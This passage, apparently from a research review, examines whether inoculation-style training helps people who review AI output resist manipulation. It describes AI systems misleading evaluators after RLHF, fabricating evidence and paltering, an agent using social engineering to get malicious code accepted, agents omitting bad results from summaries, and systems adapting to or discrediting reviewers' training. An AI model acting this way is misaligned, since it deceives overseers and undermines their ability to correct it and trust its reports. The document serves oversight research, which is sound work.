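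In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. This was partly because it failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those, it often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as without the instruction.

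The remaining effect is more worrying for an overseer. The chatbot had mostly stopped inventing evidence, but it could still pick suggestive facts, leave out context and put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. This tactic, which psychologists call paltering, also worked without the instruction to be accurate. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost the same as the overall average of 11.9. Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers cannot flag individual claims that are technically accurate.

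Developers can limit how readily their models promote conspiracy theories. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.

An employer might as well instruct an AI system to be accurate, since doing so takes little effort. However, the instruction only helps if the system follows it, and part of an overseer's job is to find out whether it does.

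### From paid experiments to paid reviewers

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that these results will matter as much in the world as some people fear. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory a persuader first has to get someone's attention and then shift a view the person may already hold. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend to the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them.

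This is a good argument about elections but a weaker one about oversight. An employer pays reviewers to read what the AI system produces, so the system already has their attention. Reviewers also often have no opinion on a piece of work until they read it.

The effects fade, but that doesn't help a reviewer much either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A code reviewer may approve a change within minutes of reading the case for it, without the months a voter might have to return to an earlier opinion before an election.

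In other ways reviewers are better placed than the participants. They know they are dealing with an AI system that makes mistakes, and they can often check its output by running a test or opening the original file, which isn't possible with a political opinion. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily a reviewer would accept a wrong answer to a factual question. They are probably a better guide to judgement calls, such as whether a line of research is promising.

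### When reviewers' approval trains the model

Some reviewers shape the models they judge, because developers train those models on the reviewers' preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If reviewers miss certain errors, this training rewards answers that contain them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an early demonstration that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models more convincing without making them more correct. After this training, the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24% on reading comprehension and by 18% on programming. The researchers had not set out to make the models deceptive.

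Those models are long out of date, but more recent experiments have found related problems. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used simulated customers to train a model to write more persuasive product descriptions. Real people then preferred its descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. A model can therefore get better at persuading people without any real people taking part in its training.

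*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models rewarded only for how far they change someone's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because the reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, honest or not. The models also fabricated information, sometimes deceptively and sometimes by hallucinating, which means producing false statements without aiming to deceive. The researchers had some success in correcting this by giving the model explicit guidance on strategy, starting from a stronger model and including good behaviour in the reward. These changes made models both better behaved and more persuasive.

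These results suggest a problem with inoculating raters. If a course teaches them to mark down emotional language, the model earns less reward for using it and learns to avoid it, but errors that the raters miss still earn full reward. After several rounds of training, the model's misleading answers might contain very few of the tactics from the course. This is only a prediction based on how the reward works, because none of these studies tested raters who had taken such a course.

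### Accepting an answer nobody argued for

A system that checks medical scans might mark one "normal" without giving a reason, and a busy doctor might move on to the next. In experiments, physicians have also followed wrong AI advice. Over-reliance means accepting an answer because of where it came from, which differs from being persuaded by the content of a message. An employer could test which is happening by removing the explanations from some of the AI system's answers. If reviewers accepted those answers as often as the ones with explanations, the explanations were not what convinced them.

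Relying on AI can be reasonable. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone will score higher by copying a system that is right 75% of the time. But a reviewer who always copies the system will never catch its errors.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in roughly this position. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and answered again, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was wrong for exactly one of the four.

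Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but would have scored 75% by copying it. When the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, they ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.10 for the untrained reviewer in the earlier example. This slightly overstates participants' ability to detect errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot itself supported the right answer during the conversation.

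Before the conversation, half of the participants had to consider arguments for both answers, all written by a language model. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did when the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this last comparison.

The improvement may come more from suspicion than from better judgement. Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer, with no clear sign that they resisted its wrong answers more than its right ones. The probabilities they gave were also less accurate on average, because the chatbot was usually right and the other group trusted it more.

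The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

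After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This still happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Most statements in a wrong answer may be correct, and each one a reviewer confirms can make the whole answer seem more reliable, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

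Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than everyone in the main study, but ten people are too few to show whether reviewers should work alone first.

Over-reliance and persuasion can be hard to separate in practice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analysed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

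Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the specialists were persuaded or went along with the agent without being convinced. Neither of the options the specialists were choosing between was wrong, so following the agent was not an error in itself. The danger is that many reviewers using the same agent would all favor the same option, each believing they had chosen independently. A course on manipulation would not have helped the specialists, because the agent argued honestly.

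### Two summaries of one experiment

Suppose that an AI agent has tested a tool for finding faults in software, and a reviewer has to decide whether the company should adopt it. The agent ran the tool five times, each time on 200 programs with deliberately planted faults. The tool found 93%, 91%, 95% and 92% of the faults in the first four runs, but only 41% in the fifth. The agent might write either of these summaries:

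> **Summary A:** The tool found 93%, 91%, 95% and 92% of the planted faults in four runs of 200 programs each. In a fifth run it found 41%. A configuration error may explain this result, but I have not repeated the run.

> **Summary B:** The tool found 93%, 91%, 95% and 92% of the planted faults in four runs of 200 programs each, an average of 93%.

Both summaries are calm in tone, and every statement in them is true. But Summary B leaves out the fifth run, so a reader would expect the tool to find about 93% of faults, when the average over all five runs was 82%. The reader would also not know that the tool can miss more than half of the faults. Summary B is therefore misleading, whatever the agent's reason for the omission.

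Neither summary uses emotional language, false dichotomies, or any of the other tactics from the inoculation videos or *Bad News*, so even a reviewer who had learned those tactics well could not use them to tell the two summaries apart.

Making reviewers more suspicious would not solve the problem either. A more suspicious reviewer might reject both summaries, or might reject only Summary A, the honest one, because it reports a bad result and then gives what sounds like an excuse.

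A lesson on selective reporting might be a useful addition to the training, but the reviewer still couldn't see the omission by reading Summary B more carefully, because the missing run appears only in the agent's log. The lesson would have to teach reviewers the habit of comparing the number of runs in every summary with the number in the log.

If each comparison takes ten minutes and one summary in twenty leaves out a run, a reviewer with this habit will spend 200 minutes, on average, for every omission found. That may be worthwhile for an important decision. The company could reduce this time by having its software attach a complete list of runs to every summary, as long as the agent could not edit the list.

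### Which errors a trained reader could see

The table sorts misleading output by what a reviewer could notice in the text itself.

| Kind of output | Example | Visible sign in the text | How to find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure or a false choice | "Approve this today or we will lose customer data" | The tactic | Read carefully |
| Contradiction | Two explanations of the same bug that cannot both be true | The conflict, if both explanations are there | Ask further questions |
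| Many claims, some of them false | A report with 40 figures | Only its length | Check a sample of the figures |
| One false claim | A calm answer with a wrong number | None | Check the source |
| Selective true claims | Summary B | None | Look at the full record |
| A wrong answer with no argument | "No faults found" | None | Do the task independently |
| One-sided advice on a judgement call | An honest case for one of two methods | An argument, but no error | Get the case for the other method |

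Inoculation is best suited to the first row, and AI systems sometimes produce output of this kind. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes the agent that tried to get malicious code accepted last summer as using social engineering, or manipulating people to get past security. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulation of decisions about purchases and personal conflicts in an experiment with 233 people. Its concern was AI systems that exploit people's biases and emotional vulnerabilities, and a course on tactics could at least describe those biases and vulnerabilities.

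Reviewers can also spot contradictions, but they may have to draw them out. In 40 conversations in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants corrected the chatbot's answer by getting it to contradict itself, by combining its responses to different questions, or both. The researchers warn that this may stop working with systems that are more consistent.

For the remaining rows, the reviewer needs information from outside the text, which a lesson on tactics does not supply.

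None of these studies shows how common each kind of error is in real review work, and the mix probably differs between jobs. A company could find out by sorting the errors its reviewers have missed into the rows of the table. A course on manipulation tactics would be worth buying if most of them fell in the first row, but if most were wrong numbers and missing results, the money would be better spent on giving reviewers the time and access to check them.

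## Protection against tactics that were not taught

Trainers can teach reviewers only the tactics they already know about, and a new AI system may use others. Inoculation would be far more useful if it also protected people against arguments and tactics that the course didn't cover, an effect researchers call cross-protection. The evidence for cross-protection is fairly good when the new material is similar to what was taught, such as a new argument against the same belief, but it doesn't extend to anything close to a reviewer's work.

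### New arguments against the same belief

In McGuire's 1961 experiment, described earlier, refuting two arguments against a truism gave no protection against an attack that used two others minutes later. Papageorgis and McGuire got a different result the same year. They tested whether refuting some of the arguments against a belief would protect it in general, and they left a week between the refutation and the attack.

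*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reports that students' average belief on the usual 15-point scale was 13.23 without an attack and 5.73 after an attack with no defence. After an attack, the average was 9.25 for students who had already seen the attack's arguments refuted and 8.70 for those who had seen different arguments refuted. Refuting different arguments therefore prevented about 40% of the drop in belief, and the difference between the two refutation groups could have been due to chance. In a later experiment with no delay, refuting different arguments prevented about 30% of the drop, and refuting the same arguments prevented about 60%.

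McGuire thought the delay mattered because it gives people time to prepare. If so, protection should grow for a while and then shrink as the motivation to prepare wears off. Later research does not fit this explanation well. The number of counterarguments inoculated people could produce held steady in the days after the treatment. Even in the one-week experiment, inoculated students thought of only slightly more replies to the attack than other students did, and that difference could easily have been due to chance.

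The defences had a clearer effect on how credible the students found the attack. Students who had read no defence rated its arguments 53.7 out of 70, compared with 46.5 for those who had read refutations of different arguments and 45.2 for those who had read refutations of the same ones. Students who had read refutations may have come to distrust any criticism of the truism. The experiment included no sound criticism, so it could not test whether they would have dismissed that too.

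Still, studies other than McGuire's support the basic finding. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) found that inoculation protects people whether it refutes the arguments they later face or different ones, with no significant difference between the two. Fransen and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis included none of McGuire's experiments, because his papers reported too few statistics. In an experiment by Ivanov, Pfau and Parker, 433 people faced more than one attack on an opinion they already held. An additional attack weakened the protection somewhat, but it made no difference whether that attack repeated the first one's content or used new content.

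The closest match in oversight is a standing rule, such as a company's ban on letting AI agents read customer data. If the company teaches its staff to answer two common arguments for making an exception, these experiments give some reason to hope that the staff would also resist a third argument they weren't taught to answer.

However, a new argument does not necessarily use a new tactic. McGuire's attack passages all took the same form, so a student who had learned to doubt one could doubt the others without further teaching.

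### From one subject to another

Most reviewers need protection that extends beyond what they were taught, because each piece of work raises a new question. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) describes an early success by Parker and colleagues, who inoculated college students against unprotected sex and found that the protection carried over to binge drinking.

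A follow-up with 118 people tested three related topics that the inoculation message had not covered. On two of them, inoculated people felt more threat, argued back more and changed their attitudes less than a control group. Arguing back seemed to account for most of the protection. This is more encouraging than protection from a general fall in credibility, because a person who argues back has at least considered the reasons given. With so few participants, it is hard to tell whether the third topic was a real exception.

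Other researchers have taught people to recognize a tactic in one subject and tested them on another. Cook and colleagues, whose experiment Lewandowsky and Yesilada also describe, used the fake expert, someone presented as an authority who lacks the relevant expertise. Learning how the tobacco industry had used this tactic to try to undermine the medical consensus on smoking protected participants against it in material about climate change. But participants had also read a warning that people question the consensus on climate change for political reasons, so they already knew to be careful about that subject.

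Lewandowsky and Yesilada avoided this problem. They made a five-minute animated video about three tactics (hasty generalisation, appeals to emotion and setting groups against each other) and took all the examples from general politics, without mentioning Islam. About half of the 591 UK participants watched it, and the rest watched a video about bitcoin and the origin of money. Everyone then saw either an Islamophobic video or a radical-Islamist one. Whichever they saw, the inoculated participants found it less reliable and agreed with it less than the other group did.

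Lewandowsky and Yesilada hoped for a "broad spectrum vaccine", and the result does show that a lesson can work without mentioning the subject. But the tactics were not new, because the researchers had written both extremist scripts around the three taught in the lesson. No one watched a fair and accurate video about Islam, so the results would have looked the same if the lesson had made people suspicious of every video on the subject.

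### Facts or logic

Refuting specific claims can protect people better than a general lesson, which gives trainers a reason to cover specific claims. *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda* (Banas and Miller, 2013) tested two kinds of message on people before they watched part of *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. A fact-based message refuted claims from the film, and a logic-based one explained errors in the reasoning behind such theories. Both made people more resistant, but the fact-based message worked better.

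This comparison favoured the fact-based message, because the film made the claims that message had refuted. A second film with different claims would have been a better test of the logic-based message. Thomas Zerback's team found an even sharper difference in research on astroturfing, which uses fake accounts to make an opinion look popular. Only rebuttals of the exact arguments in the fake comments protected people.

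Other results conflict with these. In an experiment with 165 people and an excerpt from the anti-vaccination film *Vaxxed*, facts and logic protected people equally well. Another experiment, described on the climate misinformation website Cranky Uncle, used Instagram posts on the myth that carbon dioxide is good because it is plant food. Overall, logic reduced belief in the myth more than facts did. Facts worked as well as logic only when they came after the myth, but an inoculation has to come before it.

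A general message may also suit a wider range of people. In an experiment with 540 unvaccinated American adults, messages about specific claims protected only people who already viewed COVID-19 vaccines favourably. General messages also helped people who did not, unless they also saw messages debunking the claims. An employer might face a similar division between reviewers who already check the AI system's work carefully and those who have come to trust it too much.

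Specific inoculation is sometimes stronger, but not reliably, and the value of that extra strength depends on how often the same errors return. In the earlier invented example, an untrained reviewer caught 30 of 50 misleading outputs, or 60%. Suppose 10 of the 50 repeat a known fault, such as calling a software function that does not exist. If a lesson on these faults raises the catch rate for them to 90%, the reviewer catches three more outputs. A lesson on a tactic that appears in 20 of the 50, and raises the catch rate for those to 70%, adds only two.

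The lesson on known faults would also cause few false alarms, because sound code does not call nonexistent functions. But if the next version of the AI system repeats only four of the old faults, the lesson will help overseers catch about one extra fault instead of three. Trainers would have to keep rewriting it, while the lesson on the tactic might stay useful longer.

### When the persuader knows about the training

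Banas and Miller also tried to undo the inoculation. They had some participants first read a warning against the inoculation message itself, which they called metainoculation. The inoculation then protected those participants less. Even without such a warning, people may turn against a course if they feel it is telling them what to think.

An AI system could discredit a reviewer's training without saying anything false. It could point out that players of *Bad News* came to doubt true tweets as well as false ones, and suggest that the reviewer is making the same mistake. Sometimes the suggestion would be right, and the reviewer would be about to reject sound work. The training may not help the reviewer judge whether it is right in a particular case.

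In the experiment, the discrediting message came before the inoculation. A reviewer would normally take the course first and hear the criticism later, and it is unclear whether later criticism would do as much harm. But a system that works with the same reviewer for months has time to lower that person's opinion of the next course before it starts.

A system can also adapt by dropping the tactics that reviewers have learned to spot. It could learn to do this through training on reviewers' ratings, as described earlier, or within a single conversation. Even if the employer kept the course materials secret, the system could infer some of their content from the reviewer's replies. For example, if a reviewer objected twice to emotional language, the system could stop using it.

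People reading the news face a weaker version of this problem. Propagandists can also change their tactics, but they seldom learn how a particular reader reacted and write a new version for that reader within seconds. The film *Loose Change*, for example, is the same for every viewer.

An employer can partly protect reviewers with rules that apply even if the reviewers stop trusting the course. If nobody can merge a change until its tests have run on a separate machine, the tests will run even when the AI system has convinced the reviewer that the course was nonsense. The system would then have to persuade someone to waive the rule, and the employer can make that harder by requiring a second person to agree.

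### How far the training has to reach

The levels of transfer in the table differ in what changes between the course and the job. In the examples, reviewers have learned to resist false urgency by reading short messages about business decisions.

| What is new | Example | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A false deadline for a database change, when the course used one for signing a contract | Repeated successes |
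| The tactic | A fake expert instead of a false deadline | Very little, some of it negative |
| The medium | A false deadline during a long conversation | Some, but mostly for films and social media posts |
| The task | A program or research result that contains an error | None from these experiments |

The videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested in 2022 helped viewers spot the tactics they had been taught, even in posts they had never seen. This kind of transfer would be enough for a reviewer if misleading AI output kept using a small number of tactics.

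The second row is the strict version of the premise, and hardly any studies have tested it directly. The best evidence comes from *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, described earlier. In its experiments, inoculation against emotional manipulation did not reduce engagement with invented posts that used other tactics. People's beliefs might still have changed, so this doesn't rule out transfer, but it is a bad sign. Trainers could teach more tactics, as *Bad News* does with six, but even a longer list could leave some out.

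A change of medium seems to matter less. Written messages protected people against *Loose Change* and *Vaxxed*, and short videos helped people judge written posts. In all of these cases, the lesson had covered the claims or the kind of reasoning that people later saw, and the films and posts were not interactive. AI-literacy training has reduced persuasion in several scenarios with live AI systems, which is more relevant evidence for this row.

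The last step differs from the others because it requires a different skill. A reviewer can notice false urgency by reading a message and asking how its writer is trying to influence them. To find a loop that stops one item too early, the reviewer has to follow what the program does, and there may be no persuasive message at all. Inoculation theory gives no reason to expect that practice at noticing manipulation will make reviewers better at finding bugs.

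Reviewers will often face several of these changes at once. An engineer who took a course on fake news might have to judge an unfamiliar tactic in a conversation about code. The experiments mostly changed one or two things at a time, so even success in each of the first three rows would not show that training would still protect people when all three changes occur together.

### Wariness in general

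Supporters of inoculation might reply that it teaches people to suspect that any confident, well-written message may be meant to mislead them. On this view, the lesson applies even to tactics nobody has named. The follow-up to Parker's work on risky behaviour fits this view, since people argued back on topics the training had never mentioned. So does an experiment in *Analyzing the prophylactic and therapeutic role of inoculation to facilitate resistance* (Mason, Compton and colleagues, 2023), where inoculated participants became more negative about conspiracy theories in general and scored lower on a measure of general conspiracist belief.

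But suspicion alone would produce the same results. Some conspiracies are real, including the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking, which Cook and colleagues used to teach people about fake experts. Someone who had learned to reject every claim of a conspiracy would also reject the true claim that the tobacco industry conspired.

In an experiment on climate change and genetically modified food, inoculated people were less likely to choose headlines that featured fake experts and less likely to believe those experts' claims, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that inoculation led people to choose accurate news more often. A reviewer with the same habits would avoid some bad output without getting better at recognising good output.

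Feeling wary does not guarantee resistance either. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation messages could protect people's New Year's resolutions against the temptation to give them up. The messages made people feel that their resolutions were under threat, as intended, but did not strengthen their attitudes, their confidence or their intention to keep going. Compton and Ivanov found that the explicit warning in an inoculation message may create most of the threat people feel. The warning is also the cheapest part of a course to produce, so an employer might be tempted to send reviewers only the warning.

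Wariness could still help if it made reviewers check more outputs instead of rejecting more. Checking works against untaught tactics because an invented test result will fail to reproduce however the AI system presented it. But reviewers have time to check only some outputs, and a reviewer who is equally wary of all of them has no way to choose which to check. In that case, an employer could skip the course and have reviewers check a random sample.

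## Tests of training and warnings in conversation with AI

Most inoculation experiments end with a fixed text or film, but an AI system can answer a reviewer's objections and change its approach. In 2026, several research groups published experiments in which people talked to a live AI system, either after training or with software that warned them during the conversation. Both the training and the warnings made people harder to persuade, but only one experiment properly checked whether people still took good advice.

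### Why people argue less with an AI

Researchers expect inoculation to work partly by getting people to argue back, since it gives them both replies and a reason to use them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed their partner was another participant, and others believed it was a chatbot. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

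In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many explained that an AI cannot hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a partner whose mind cannot change. Arguing also makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue lose some of their resistance to persuasion.

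Three variations on the experiment support this account. When the researchers told participants that they could persuade the AI, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when the partner's case came as a single message that participants could not answer.

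People may also be less critical of an AI for other reasons. Stanford University (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages if they believed the messages came from an AI. They thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. An employer would need to tell reviewers who think arguing is pointless that the system can change its answer, and show reviewers who think AI is unbiased examples of its bias.

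A reviewer normally knows that the other party is an AI, so this reluctance to argue could weaken inoculation where overseers most need it. They may learn a good reply in training but never use it. The reluctance would also add to the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues traced to the amount of information AI systems supply, because Tomaino's participants faced the same model whatever they believed about it.

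Telling reviewers to try to change the system's mind would take almost no effort. However, the discussion about when to exercise could not show whether arguing improves judgement, because that question has no correct answer. Arguing strengthens whatever position a person started with, so a code reviewer who begins with a mistaken objection might become more attached to it. The instruction would also do little for reviewers who grade a finished report, because they are in the same position as the participants who received a single message.

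Arguing with a model doesn't necessarily bring out the truth either. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it harder. A reviewer might take this persistence as a sign that the answer is right.

### Labels

The simplest warning is a label stating that an AI wrote the text. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found such labels do not reliably reduce a message's influence. Tomaino's results suggest that in a conversation, a label might increase the message's influence by discouraging people from arguing.

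More specific labels can fail too. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites an experiment on sponsored products in a shopping task. Fewer than one in four participants noticed that they were being steered, and marking the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment the paper cites, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the option it promoted.

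Reviewers of AI output already know without a label that an AI wrote it. To help them, training or a warning would have to add new information, such as how AI systems persuade people or which reply in a conversation deserves a second look.

### Training before the conversation

Fan and colleagues developed LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next piece of a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Some of the material is about persuasion. For example, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

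Like *Bad News*, LLMimic has players produce the kind of material they may later face. But it mainly teaches how AI systems work and does not prepare people for particular arguments, so it is related to inoculation but not an example of it.

The researchers tested it on 274 adults in the United States. About half played the game, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o in one of three scenarios:

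- In the charity scenario, the chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- In the malicious scenario, it tried to get money out of the participant by any means, without any particular cause.
- In the hotel scenario, it helped the participant book a stay in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

The chatbot succeeded if the participant agreed to pay or chose the hotel it was promoting. Playing LLMimic reduced the odds of success by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 0.96, or from 0.34 to 0.99 after allowing for differences between the scenarios, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

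A 42% cut in the odds means a smaller cut in the number of people persuaded. In the malicious scenario, 32.4% of the people who watched the video agreed to pay. If the overall odds ratio applied there, about 22% of those who played the game would have agreed.

The chatbot persuaded LLMimic players less often in all three scenarios, including the honest appeal for a real charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to make players more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. A reviewer with this resistance would also reject an AI system's correct explanations more often.

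The researchers also saw some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, LLMimic players promised more to the charity than the others ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and participants knew they would not pay real money.

LLMimic players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. Fan and colleagues count this as encouraging, which seems generous, because when they had a language model classify the chatbot's tactics, the most common were biased presentation of information and appeals to scarcity. Reviewers who came to see such a system as more truthful would be judging it less accurately.

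It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. An employer who wanted to shorten the game would therefore have no good way to decide which parts to keep. The experiment measured only immediate effects, because everyone used the chatbot in the same session as the training.

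Conversation can also be part of the training. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MindFort, a system whose chatbot debates with people to get them to develop and rehearse answers to misleading health claims. The researchers used lessons on four health topics with 65 participants to compare the chatbot with reading about a topic, writing a refutation, and no treatment.

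In each lesson, participants then read a five-paragraph attack on a true claim that misused citations, and rated their certainty about the claim on McGuire's 15-point scale. The chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing did, after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial susceptibility. Participants were right to keep believing these claims, unlike the students in McGuire's experiment who defended yearly chest X-rays.

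However, the attack was a fixed text that came straight after the treatment. The experiment shows that a chatbot can deliver inoculation, but it didn't test whether people could then resist persuasion by a chatbot. It would be a much better test for overseers if a chatbot also carried out the attack and kept replying to objections. MindFort does at least give people practice in arguing with an AI, which Tomaino's participants were reluctant to do.

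### A briefing beforehand or a warning at the time

In one experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance briefings with live warnings about dark patterns, which are tricks that steer users against their own interests. A chatbot based on GPT-4o helped 150 people plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers instructed it to use one of five dark patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. The patterns were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and encouraging something harmful.

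There were five groups of 30 people. Two groups read a briefing on these five patterns before they started, and one of them also had to write an example. Two other groups had no briefing, but a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a second AI model detected a dark pattern, and a message then prompted the user to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. The fifth group had no help.

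| Help | Share of steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the dismissable live warning differed significantly from no help. The dismissable warning beat the two briefings by about six percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly five points, so the experiment doesn't show that live warnings work and briefings do not.

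The briefings may well have worked. The two briefed groups together averaged 12 points below the group without help, a gap of about three standard errors. Combining groups after seeing the results makes the comparison less trustworthy, but it is still modest evidence for training. However, the briefings covered exactly the five patterns that the chatbot went on to use, which gave them a big advantage.

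Requiring a written reply did not help, although the researchers had expected that version of the live warning to work best. The two live warnings did not differ significantly, so it is too early to conclude that the extra effort did harm.

Participants could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% never did. The briefed groups flagged about 10% of the dark patterns and people without help flagged 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. People with the dismissable warning followed fewer suggestions but flagged hardly any more dark patterns. People flagged claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other pattern, yet they still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with such claims.

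Noticing a tactic and resisting it therefore seem to be partly separate skills. An employer who tests a course with a quiz on recognising tactics, like the one that followed the YouTube videos, could miss an effect on decisions or infer one that does not exist.

Following a suggestion was not always a mistake either, since a chatbot can flatter someone and still recommend a good museum. The clearest bad decision was choosing a Paris hotel that the chatbot praised even though it cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The groups were small: half of the people without help (15) chose the hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those who had the dismissable warning.

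The live warnings were often wrong. In the group that could dismiss them, the detector missed about one of the ten dark patterns planned for each person and gave about four warnings on the 18 replies that had none planned. Roughly a third of the warnings were therefore false when judged against the researchers' plan, although the chatbot did not always follow it exactly.

A larger share of warnings would be false in ordinary review work. If only one reply in twenty were manipulative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about five in six warnings would be false. Reviewers might soon dismiss all warnings without reading them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got used to repeated warnings.

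### Naming the tactics as they happen

Smith, Rogers and colleagues gave people much more detail in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions, and could choose from 17 manipulative tactics.

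About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial followed. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Participants could click the tag to see the exact phrase, how it might be affecting them and what hidden goal it might serve. The other participants used the same chatbot without these features.

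Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. The 12-point difference is half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), and it remained when the researchers controlled for the topic and people's starting beliefs.

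Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, though, so someone who stopped believing anything it wrote would have done very well. People with DISARM came to see the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and in this case they were right. The experiment did not test how they would treat honest advice, including advice the software had tagged by mistake. It also had no group that saw only the general notice, so the detailed tags may have added little to that notice.

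The bigger obstacle to using DISARM at work is that the software took its tags from the chatbot's private plans. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic it was about to use. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on which tactics 100 replies contained, and a language model's answers barely matched theirs.

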